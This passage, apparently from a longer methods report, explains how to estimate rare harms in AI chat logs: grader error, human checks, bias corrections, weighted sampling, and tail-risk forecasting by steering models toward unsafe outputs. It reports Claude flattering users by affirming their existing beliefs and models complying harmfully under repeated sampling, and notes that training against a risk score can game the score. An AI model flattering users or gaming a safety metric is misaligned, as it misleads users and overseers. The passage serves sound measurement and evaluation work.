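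When the screen and the grader miss the same records, the cascade finds more of the harm than it would if their errors were independent, but the screen's losses are harder to see. Suppose eight of 100 harmful records use euphemisms that neither stage recognises, and each stage also misses two that the other catches. Each stage catches 90, and the cascade finds 88. A researcher who checks the screen by running the grader on every record will see the grader flag 90 of the harmful ones. The screen dropped only two of those 90, so it appears to lose about 2% of the harmful records when it loses 10%.

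The screen and the grader in the Microsoft cascade probably make some of the same errors, because the screen learned from the grader's labels. The grader's own sensitivity was 77.9%. If the screen kept 90% of cases and its errors were independent of the grader's, the cascade's sensitivity would be about 0.9 × 77.9%, or 70%. The measured figure was 76.1%. The screen may also have kept more than 90% of the test cases, which would explain some of the difference.

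Sharma and colleagues checked their screen against their full grader on 5,000 conversations from user feedback. The screen removed 78.4% of all the conversations and about 12% of those the grader rated moderate or severe on any scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the screening and Claude Opus 4.5 the grading, so the 12% excludes any harm that both models missed. In the main sample of random traffic, the screen removed 92.6% of conversations and may have removed a different share of the moderate or severe ones.

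Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to test questions and found that two models often agreed even when both were wrong. The correlation was stronger between more accurate models and between related ones.

A screen's average loss can also hide a very large loss on one kind of harm. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades that look for attacks in web traffic. A language model alone caught 99% of one type of attack that was absent from its training data. When a simple text classifier first narrowed the traffic to the most suspicious 20%, the cascade caught only 19% of these attacks. With a screen that looked for unusual requests instead, the cascade caught 97% of them, but only 29% of recent attacks that bypassed authentication.

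To estimate how many harmful records a screen misses, researchers have to read some of the records it discards. Suppose a log of a million conversations contains 760 harmful ones, and the screen passes 30,000 conversations that include 684 of them. The other 76 are among the 970,000 discarded conversations, or about one in 12,800. A random check of 1,000 discarded conversations has a 92% chance of finding none. Researchers would have to check about 38,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling heavily just below the screen's threshold and weighting the results accordingly is more efficient, but researchers still need a smaller random sample from the rest because an unfamiliar harm may receive a very low score.

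### Checking the grader against people

People need to read flagged records to see how many flags are correct, and unflagged records to find missed cases. For each label, Moore and colleagues checked ten messages that the grader had flagged and ten random ones, 560 in all. The flagged messages give a rough estimate of each label's precision, but ten random messages will almost never include a missed case of something rare.

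Human readers also disagree. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A grader that matches one expert 75% of the time may therefore be about as good as another expert.

Raw agreement also includes matches that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa removes these:

κ = (a - e) / (1 - e)

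Here a is the observed share of records on which two readers agree, and e is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Suppose the two readers each flag ten records out of 1,000, none of them the same. They agree on 980 records, or 98%, but e is 98.02%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

In the study by Moore and colleagues, agreement among the human readers was 0.613 on a version of kappa for several readers, and agreement between the grader and the human majority was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa. The grader therefore agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with one another. Akpinar and colleagues had only one human annotator, so they can't make this comparison.

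The records chosen for a check also limit what it can show. Sharma and colleagues validated their grader on 50 English conversations, although Claude's users write in many languages. Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in other languages, and the WildChat test used only English conversations. A grader could miss most harmful replies in Hindi and all of these results would be the same. Researchers need test records in each language they report on, and people who understand its slang and indirect expressions.

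Long conversations need a separate check because a grader may overlook something said 80 turns earlier. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the human readers saw the same three earlier messages as the grader. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't detect mistakes caused by missing context, since both would make them, so at least some readers should see the entire conversation.

### High agreement and a poor severe label

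A grader can agree with people almost everywhere and still be unreliable on the cases that matter most. These invented results cover 10,000 conversations:

| Human label | Grader: none | Grader: moderate | Grader: severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9,400 | 100 | 0 |
| Moderate | 56 | 400 | 24 |
| Severe | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The grader matches the human label in 9,816 conversations, or 98.2%, and is never more than one level away. But it labels 40 conversations severe, and the human label is also severe in only 16 of them, so precision on the severe class is 40%. A report based on the grader alone would count 40 severe cases instead of 20.

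Sharma and colleagues report that their grader matched the human rating exactly in 74% of 350 judgements and came within one level in 96%. The second figure suggests that gross mistakes are rare, but it counts "severe" as acceptable when the human chose "moderate", so it provides little support for a published rate of severe cases. The 350 judgements also cover only 50 conversations, which a single person rated on seven scales.

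Moore and colleagues avoided this problem for two of their most serious labels by having people check every flag. The reviewers confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts, even though a flag required a score of nine from the grader. Without the check, the count of messages with violent thoughts would have been 62% too high. The 51 false flags for violent thoughts hardly affect overall accuracy across 391,562 messages, but they make up 38% of that label's flags. Checking every flag doesn't recover messages the grader missed, but it is practical when a severe label is rare enough to produce only a few hundred flags.

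### Freezing the criteria and the grader

The measured rate of harm can change because the system changed or because the measurement did. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful every month, and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95% flags 0.14% of conversations. If a new version of the grader has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.9%, the flagged share rises to 0.19%. A chart of the flagged share would show a 36% increase, even though the actual rate of harm stayed the same.

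Researchers can correct a rate for labelling errors only if they know the errors of each version of the labelling method. It is safest to keep the screen, definition, examples, instructions, model version, number of earlier turns and thresholds unchanged for the whole comparison. OpenAI warns that its future estimates of distress may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools will change.

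A newer grader may be more lenient than the old one, or worse at telling cases apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave successive versions of three models the same research proposals to score. One new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Adjusting the average can fix a uniform shift, but it can't restore distinctions that the new grader no longer makes.

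Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before relying on it. For a rare harm, that set would need many severe and borderline cases, since 200 ordinary conversations would probably contain none. When researchers switch graders, they should run both on the same records or relabel the older logs with the new one.

The grader can change even if nobody chooses to switch it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that several companies' model names can refer to different versions over time. To detect such changes, the researchers had the models score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. One model became unavailable partway through, so it never scored the English essays.

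Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes regularly mixing human-labelled records of this kind into the grader's work. Their text and human labels never change, so a lasting shift in the grader's scores on them points to a change in the grader. But running an ordinary significance test after every new score causes many false alarms. In Li's experiment, repeated tests at the 5% level raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

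Rescoring a fixed set of records can't detect a change in what users write. If people start to use a new euphemism for suicide, a frozen grader will score the old records as before but miss more of the new cases. Researchers therefore also need people to label a fresh sample from each period.

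## Estimating how often a harm occurs from imperfect labels

When a harm is rare, a grader can flag several times as many records as are actually harmful. Suppose a log of a million records contains 500 harmful ones, a prevalence of 0.05%. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags 450 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 harmless records. Only 31% of its 1,450 flags are correct, and the share of records it flags, 0.145%, is nearly three times the true prevalence.

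Researchers can correct the rate if people have checked some of the labels. The correction accounts only for labelling errors, so the corrected rate still doesn't cover unlogged use.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flagged rate adds together the correct flags on harmful records and the false flags on harmless ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 - specificity) × (1 - prevalence)

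Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

In the example, this is (0.00145 + 0.999 - 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 - 1), or 0.00045 / 0.899, which recovers the true 0.05%. The subtraction in the numerator removes the false flags, and dividing by the denominator corrects for the missed cases.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model graders, estimating sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled records. The denominator is zero for a grader that flags harmful and harmless records equally often, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The grader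 in the example is good enough to avoid this problem, but a tiny error in its estimated specificity can still change the numerator by as much as the prevalence itself.

If researchers believe the grader's specificity is 99.95%, they will expect about 500 false flags among the same 1,450 flagged records instead of 1,000, and their estimate will roughly double.

| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
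|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.95% | 90% | 0.106% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.050% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 0.056% |
| 99.85% | 90% | -0.006% |

Lowering the assumed sensitivity by ten percentage points raises the estimate by only an eighth. The estimate in the last row is negative, which is impossible for a prevalence. This happens whenever the flagged rate is below the false-flag rate, the share of harmless records that the test flags (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024).

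False flags are also the main source of error at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that they therefore tune their grader's prompt to minimise false flags while keeping sensitivity acceptable. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but as a rule of thumb they apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-flag rate is 69% of the measured rate.

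False flags inflate estimates of low rates, so Dobi and colleagues are suspicious of sudden increases. When an increase triggers an alert, they rerun the grader on the same items and have experts check the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

### Finding out the specificity

People have to check many harmless records to measure a specificity this close to 100%. If they check 1,000 and find one false flag, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-flag rate is 0.018% to 0.56%, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.14%. They would have to check about 470,000 harmless records to estimate the prevalence to within a fifth of its value.

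Researchers can include this uncertainty in the final interval, but only if the grader made enough errors when it was checked to estimate it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The grader had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. The researchers redrew both error rates from these results 10,000 times, along with the sample of papers, and recalculated the estimate each time, setting negative values to zero. This procedure can fail for a grader that rarely mislabels harmless records. With a specificity of 99.9%, a grader would have a 91% chance of making no errors on 94 harmless records. Every redraw would then give a specificity of 100%, and the interval would omit the uncertainty about specificity, which is the largest source of doubt.

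Reading the flagged records is much less work. All the false flags are among these 1,450 records, so someone who reads every one will learn that 450 are correctly flagged without having to estimate the specificity. The sensitivity is then the only unknown. If it is 90%, the log contains 500 harmful records, and if it is 80%, the log contains 563. The full correction is most useful when people can't read the flagged records, for example because of privacy rules.

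The correction also assumes that the error rates from the check apply to the whole log. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless role-play but only about 0.05% of other harmless conversations. When role-play makes up 5% of use, the overall false-flag rate is 0.1%. If role-play grows to 10%, that rate rises to about 0.15%. A researcher who still corrects with the old rate will report a prevalence of 0.10%, although the true prevalence hasn't changed.

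A new model can cause the same error if it writes in a style that the grader grades less accurately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that researchers can in principle reuse one set of error rates for several models, but only if the grader has the same error rates on all of them.

No correction can give a usable estimate when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions over several turns, includes a batch of records with no flags. The numerator of the correction formula is then zero or negative, however many failures the batch contains. The study's grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. Where the grader did flag something, the study puts that fraction into the formula, but only to illustrate the order of magnitude of the correction. The flagged rate is a share of turns, so an exact correction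 would need the share of bad turns that the grader catches. A grader that recognises one pattern in five might catch half of the bad turns or almost none, depending on how common that pattern is.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the log, and the researcher uses those labels to correct the grader's average error. For a prevalence, the method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, comes down to

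prevalence = F - (f - h)

where F is the share of the rest of the log that the grader flags, f is the share of the human-labelled sample that it flags, and h is the share of that sample that people find harmful. The part in brackets, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the amount by which the grader overstates the rate.

Suppose people label 10,000 random records and find five harmful ones, while the grader flags 15 of those 10,000. The rectifier is the grader's rate minus the human rate, 0.15% - 0.05% = 0.1%. Subtracting it from the grader's rate across all records gives an estimate of 0.145% - 0.1% = 0.045%. The method gives the right answer on average even with a bad grader. Survey statisticians have long called this calculation the difference estimator.

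A bad grader does make the estimate less precise. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(d²/n + g²/N)

where n is the number of human-labelled records, N is the number of other records, d² is the variance of the difference between the grader's label and the human one, and g² is the variance of the grader's labels. In the example, the grader disagrees with people on about 0.105% of records, which is twice the share that is harmful. With 10,000 human labels, the interval extends about 0.064 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Using only the human labels would give 0.044 points, so the grader makes the estimate worse.

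*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the grader less influence by multiplying all its labels by a number λ:

prevalence = λF - (λf - h)

The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. The best value here is about 0.31, which narrows the interval to 0.037 points on either side. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the machine labels and the human ones. For a rare harm, R² is close to the grader's precision multiplied by its sensitivity, so the reduction here is about 0.31 × 0.9, or 28%. To estimate the prevalence to within a fifth of its value, people would have to label about 138,000 records instead of 192,000. If the precision were 90%, the reduction would be 81%, but at this prevalence that precision requires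 a specificity of 99.995%.

Small samples of human-labelled records cause a worse problem. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 61% chance of containing no harmful record. People and the grader have a 35% chance of agreeing on all 1,000, which makes both the rectifier and its estimated variance zero. The formula then gives an estimate of 0.145%, with an interval of about 0.138% to 0.152%. The grader's error remains uncorrected, and the interval excludes the true rate of 0.05%. If the sample contains a single false flag and no harmful record, the estimate falls to 0.045% and the interval runs from -0.15% to 0.24%.

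These failures are consistent with the theory, because the interval formula relies on the central limit theorem, which requires a large sample. For a rare harm, the sample must be large enough to contain many disagreements between people and the grader. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on this theorem.

### Sampling by the grader's score

People's time is better spent on the records most likely to be harmful, as long as the calculation allows for the uneven sampling. The researcher gives each record a known chance of selection, which can depend on the grader's score, and counts each harmful record in the sample as one divided by that chance. A harmful record with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five. If c is a record's chance of selection and N is the number of records in the log, then

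prevalence = (1/N) × the sum of 1/c over the harmful records in the sample

Dobi and colleagues sample this way every day. Leaving aside the number of views, their sampling weight for an item is

s^γ + ε

where s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A larger γ concentrates the sample on high scores. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. The score affects which items the grader labels but never serves as a label. If the safety models get worse, the estimate therefore becomes less precise, but it stays unbiased.

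*Active Measurement* extends this idea by using each batch of human labels to improve the model used to choose the next batch. The weights keep the overall estimate unbiased as the model changes.

In the example, suppose people read 300 of the 1,450 flagged records and 3,000 of the 998,550 unflagged ones. They find 93 harmful records in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample. Each flagged record they read represents 4.83 flagged records, so the 93 represent about 450 harmful records, and the estimated prevalence is 0.045%. A random sample of 3,300 records would contain only 1.65 harmful ones on average.

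This is close to the best way to divide 3,300 readings. A standard rule in survey sampling is to make the number of readings in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the label within it. Here, that would mean reading 286 flagged and 3,014 unflagged records. The resulting estimate has about the same variance as one from 28,000 random readings. But to apply the rule, the researcher has to guess in advance how many harmful records the grader missed.

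A common measure of effective sample size doesn't show this gain because it doesn't depend on which records are harmful. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is about 3,000 here, fewer than the 3,300 readings. Dobi and colleagues also track the number of violations in the sample, which they say matters most for rare kinds of content.

### What a clean sample of unflagged records leaves open

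The grader may have missed some harmful records even if a review of 3,000 unflagged records finds none. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the unflagged records, or about 1,000, could still be harmful at 95% confidence. The log could therefore contain anywhere from 450 to about 1,450 harmful records, which puts the grader's sensitivity between 100% and 31%.

The true number of missed cases in the example is 50, so the readers had an 86% chance of finding none. If they had found one, it would have counted as 333 cases and raised the estimated prevalence from 0.045% to 0.078%.

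Records that scored just below the threshold are the obvious place to look for missed cases. Suppose there are 20,000 of them, containing 40 of the 50 missed cases. If people read an extra 2,000 of these records, they will find four harmful ones on average, each of which represents ten in the whole group. Finding four gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 16 to 103 missed cases in the group. This is enough to show that the grader is missing some cases, and the four records can be used as examples to improve the written definition.

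The extra reading hardly changes the worst case, though. The other 978,550 unflagged records have low scores, and about 2,940 of the original 3,000 readings came from them. Nearly 1,000 of these low-scoring records could still be harmful. If the researcher had moved 2,000 of the original readings to the borderline group instead of adding new ones, the upper limit on harmful records in the low-scoring group would have risen to about 2,900.

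To get a much lower limit without reading more records, researchers have to assume something about the scores. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) estimates a curve that gives the probability of a violation at each score. Researchers could fit such a curve to a small labelled sample and then add up the probabilities over the whole log. If the curve falls steadily towards zero, the low-scoring records contribute few cases. Assuming that it does is reasonable for harms that the grader detects with varying confidence, but a harmful message in slang that the grader can't interpret may score as low as a harmless one.

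Meta has people label samples of the content that users view on Facebook and Instagram, and it samples more heavily where violations are more likely. When it finds too few violations for a precise estimate, it may publish only an upper limit, such as that no more than four in 10,000 views were of terrorist propaganda. Small changes in these limits from one period to the next may not reflect any real change in how often users view violations. The same caution applies when an AI company reports "fewer than 0.1%" for a rare harm.

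### Importance sampling for harms that almost never occur

If a harm occurs once in ten million answers, even a very large human-labelled sample of the log will probably contain no case. Researchers with access to the model can instead generate thousands of answers to a particular query to estimate how likely the model is to give a harmful one. But if that chance is one in 10,000, a batch of 500 answers has only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer.

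Importance sampling reduces the number of answers required by generating them with a less safe version of the model. Suppose this version gives the harmful answer one time in ten, while the original gives it one time in 10,000. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, because it is a thousand times less likely under the original. Among 500 answers, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In general, the estimate is

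(1/k) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful answers

where k is the number of answers, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x to the query, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. The weights do the same job as in score-based sampling, except that the researcher is sampling answers the model could give instead of stored records.

The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original might give. If such an answer is much less likely under the unsafe version, it will rarely appear in the sample but will carry a very large weight when it does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, therefore keep the two versions similar. They make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They calculate this vector from the difference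 between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They can then blend the two versions' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version start the answer and the original finish it.

To show why repeated sampling matters, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B with 0.3%. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%.

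Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to produce estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest cases. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots usually don't have.

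The wording of a request can matter more than its subject. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had a five-in-a-trillion chance of answering harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. One ordinary paraphrase raised this to about 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one test question can therefore be very different from the rate of harmful answers when users ask the same thing in their own words.

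Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model but don't reweight its answers. They create a series of blends between the original model and the less safe version, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and did better than importance sampling. The test was to pick out the requests that would produce a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, so a method could rank requests well and still give the wrong rates.

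Both methods need an unsafe version in which the harm is common. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, an earlier paper by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explored what to do without one. In its experiments on very small models, with outputs that had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, importance sampling did better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating. But ARC notes that importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, whereas extrapolation can still give an estimate.

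### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, from February 2025, starts from p, the probability that the model's answer to a test query shows the harmful behaviour. They convert this to a score,

ψ = -ln(-ln p)

which rises as p rises. In a set of m queries, about i/m of all queries should have a score at least as high as the i-th highest in the set. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of this share. By extending the line, they estimate how risky the riskiest query would be in a much larger set. The justification comes from extreme value theory, according to which the highest values from many different distributions approach this straight-line pattern.

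The risk can grow quickly along such a line. Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least one in 100 million, and one query in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The straight line then implies that one query in 10,000 has a p of at least one in 100, and one query in 100,000 has a p of at least one in ten. A tester who sent 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

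Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested the method mainly on these requests. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

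| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal distribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest p among all queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but some of the true probabilities were far below one in a billion, where even a huge relative error makes no practical difference. The forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, Jones and colleagues report an average error of 0.05 in the highest p, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

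The third row of the table matters because a deployment can be dangerous even if each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

These results warrant some caution. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, although it could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller test with repeated sampling also produced accurate forecasts, though. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, but a widely used model may receive millions of times as many queries as its test set contains. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when users change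 their behaviour.

### When the test set misses a kind of failure

The forecast can be far too low even if users' behaviour doesn't change. Suppose one message in 5,000 uses an unusual phrasing that nearly always gets a harmful answer. A test set of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of these, and in that case its ten riskiest messages give no evidence of the phrasing. A million messages in deployment would include about 200 that use it.

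Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this error mathematically in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. When the test set is representative and the straight line fits, the forecast tends to be slightly too high, because the usual way of placing the highest scores on the graph makes the line too steep. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. The forecast can be much too low if the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of query. It can also be too low if the risk rises faster than a straight line among the most extreme queries.

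*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, described the tendency to over-predict as favourable to safety. In the later paper, Schwarzer and Niekum argue that over-prediction isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the model and the test set.

They also tested real messages that WildChat had marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they fitted a line to 250 messages and used it to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was about one sixtieth of the actual figure. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, and all the messages came from one dataset, but these are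 the only results here from messages that real users wrote.

Schwarzer and Niekum fix this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic messages, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error to about a third. But the training produces a different model, so a developer can't use it to learn how often the present model causes harm. Training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer, for instance by moving the harmful words to later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum found no sign of this in one test, in which they searched the full text of longer replies for a leaked password.

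### Which methods use the log itself

Only some of these methods measure what happened in a log. The others generate new answers, and most of their published tests used queries that did not come from ordinary users.

| Method | Material | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Stored records and measured error rates | Share of logged records that are harmful |
| Prediction-powered inference | Stored records and a random human-labelled sample | Share of logged records that are harmful |
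| Score-based sampling | Stored records and an uneven sample with known chances | Share of logged records that are harmful |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | Test queries and new answers | Chance of a harmful answer to each query |
| Extrapolation by Jones and colleagues | Generated queries | Risk of the riskiest queries in a larger set |
| Tests by Schwarzer and Niekum | Logged WildChat messages and, separately, artificial tasks | Accuracy of the extrapolation |

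Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could build their test sets from past usage. An operator might draw 1,000 messages at random from its log, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each, and extrapolate to a month of traffic. Sampling 10,000 ordinary answers per message would require ten million answers, while importance sampling with 500 per message would require 500,000. The test set would contain real users' phrasings, but a sample of 1,000 messages would miss most of the rare ones.

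Angell and colleagues use a grader to decide which of the 500,000 answers are harmful. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer will appear to have a chance of about 11 in 10,000. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, including the harmless ones. Before trusting such a small probability, researchers should have people read the flagged answers that contribute most to it.

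## Joining new variables to the labels to see where harm concentrates

A corrected rate is an average over all the use in a log, so it doesn't show which users are harmed or in what circumstances. To find out, researchers join other variables to the labels, such as the topic of each conversation or signs of the user's state of mind. A 2019 study of hospital software showed that this can reveal a lot.

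### Health records joined to risk scores

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

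The scores alone gave little cause for suspicion. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, and their average scores were at the 52nd and 50th percentiles. Obermeyer and colleagues then linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and insurance claims, so they could check whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. If it did, then

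E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where R is the score, H is a measure of the patient's actual health and E is the average. The two sides turned out to be far apart. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers had treated as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. The algorithm could therefore predict costs well and still rank patients badly by need.

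PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the researchers then trained a new version of the algorithm on biological data instead of insurance claims, which reduced the bias by 84%. The case is now a standard example of label bias, where the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, and differs more in one group than in another. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that, for the same problem, a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased outcome to predict. Finding this kind of bias may therefore depend less on the number of records than on having the right variable to join to them.

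### What Sharma and colleagues labelled

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two academic groups, published what they call the first large-scale analysis of how real use of AI assistants might disempower people. They wanted to know how often Claude might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into valuing economic growth over nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

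A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the labels describe a potential for distortion.

| Distortion | What the label describes | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude could leave the user with false beliefs | Claude confirms that government agents are following the user |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |
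| Action | The user leaves personal decisions to Claude | The user asks Claude what to do in most areas of life |

Sharma and colleagues also labelled four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it for daily life, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or isolation. None of these counts as a harm by itself.

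The analysis had four stages. First, a small model screened out conversations barely related to the subject, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations where the user showed malicious intent, on the grounds that Claude shouldn't empower such users. Next, a larger model graded the remaining conversations on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. It then summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Finally, the researchers grouped the summaries with Clio's method and had a model describe each group.

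The summaries added detail to the severity ratings. In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude most often agreed emphatically with something the user already believed. The next most common problem was false precision about things nobody could know, and Claude seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In cases of action distortion, Claude typically wrote complete messages for the user to send. For one group of users, it wrote romantic messages with emojis and told them, for example, to wait three or four hours before replying.

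These proportions are rough because the researchers coded groups of conversations instead of individual ones. For reality distortion, they had 132 group descriptions covering 7,200 conversations, or about 55 conversations each. If a description mentioned flattery, they counted every conversation in that group as containing it.

### Rates and the reliability of the labels

The sample contained 1,499,397 random conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, of which 110,233 passed the screen.

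| Label | Share of conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 0.072% to 0.081% |
| Signs that a belief was distorted | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Signs that an action was distorted | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |

The first interval comes from applying the Wilson formula to the published rate, and the other two come from the study. Severe potential for value judgement distortion and for action distortion was rarer than for reality distortion, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

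Reality distortion is the most common of the three types at the severe level, but action distortion is the most common when moderate cases are included. The researchers grouped 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion.

The intervals cover only sampling error, which is small in such a large sample. The screen adds more uncertainty because it missed slightly more than 10% of the moderate and severe cases in its test on rated conversations. If it missed 12% of severe cases in the main sample, correcting for this would raise the rate of severe reality distortion from 0.076% to 0.086%, which is outside the interval.

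The grader's high agreement with the human labels is also only limited reassurance, because ratings one level apart count as matches, while most of the study's comparisons depend on separating mild cases from moderate ones. Action distortion, the most common of the three, was also particularly hard for the grader to rate.

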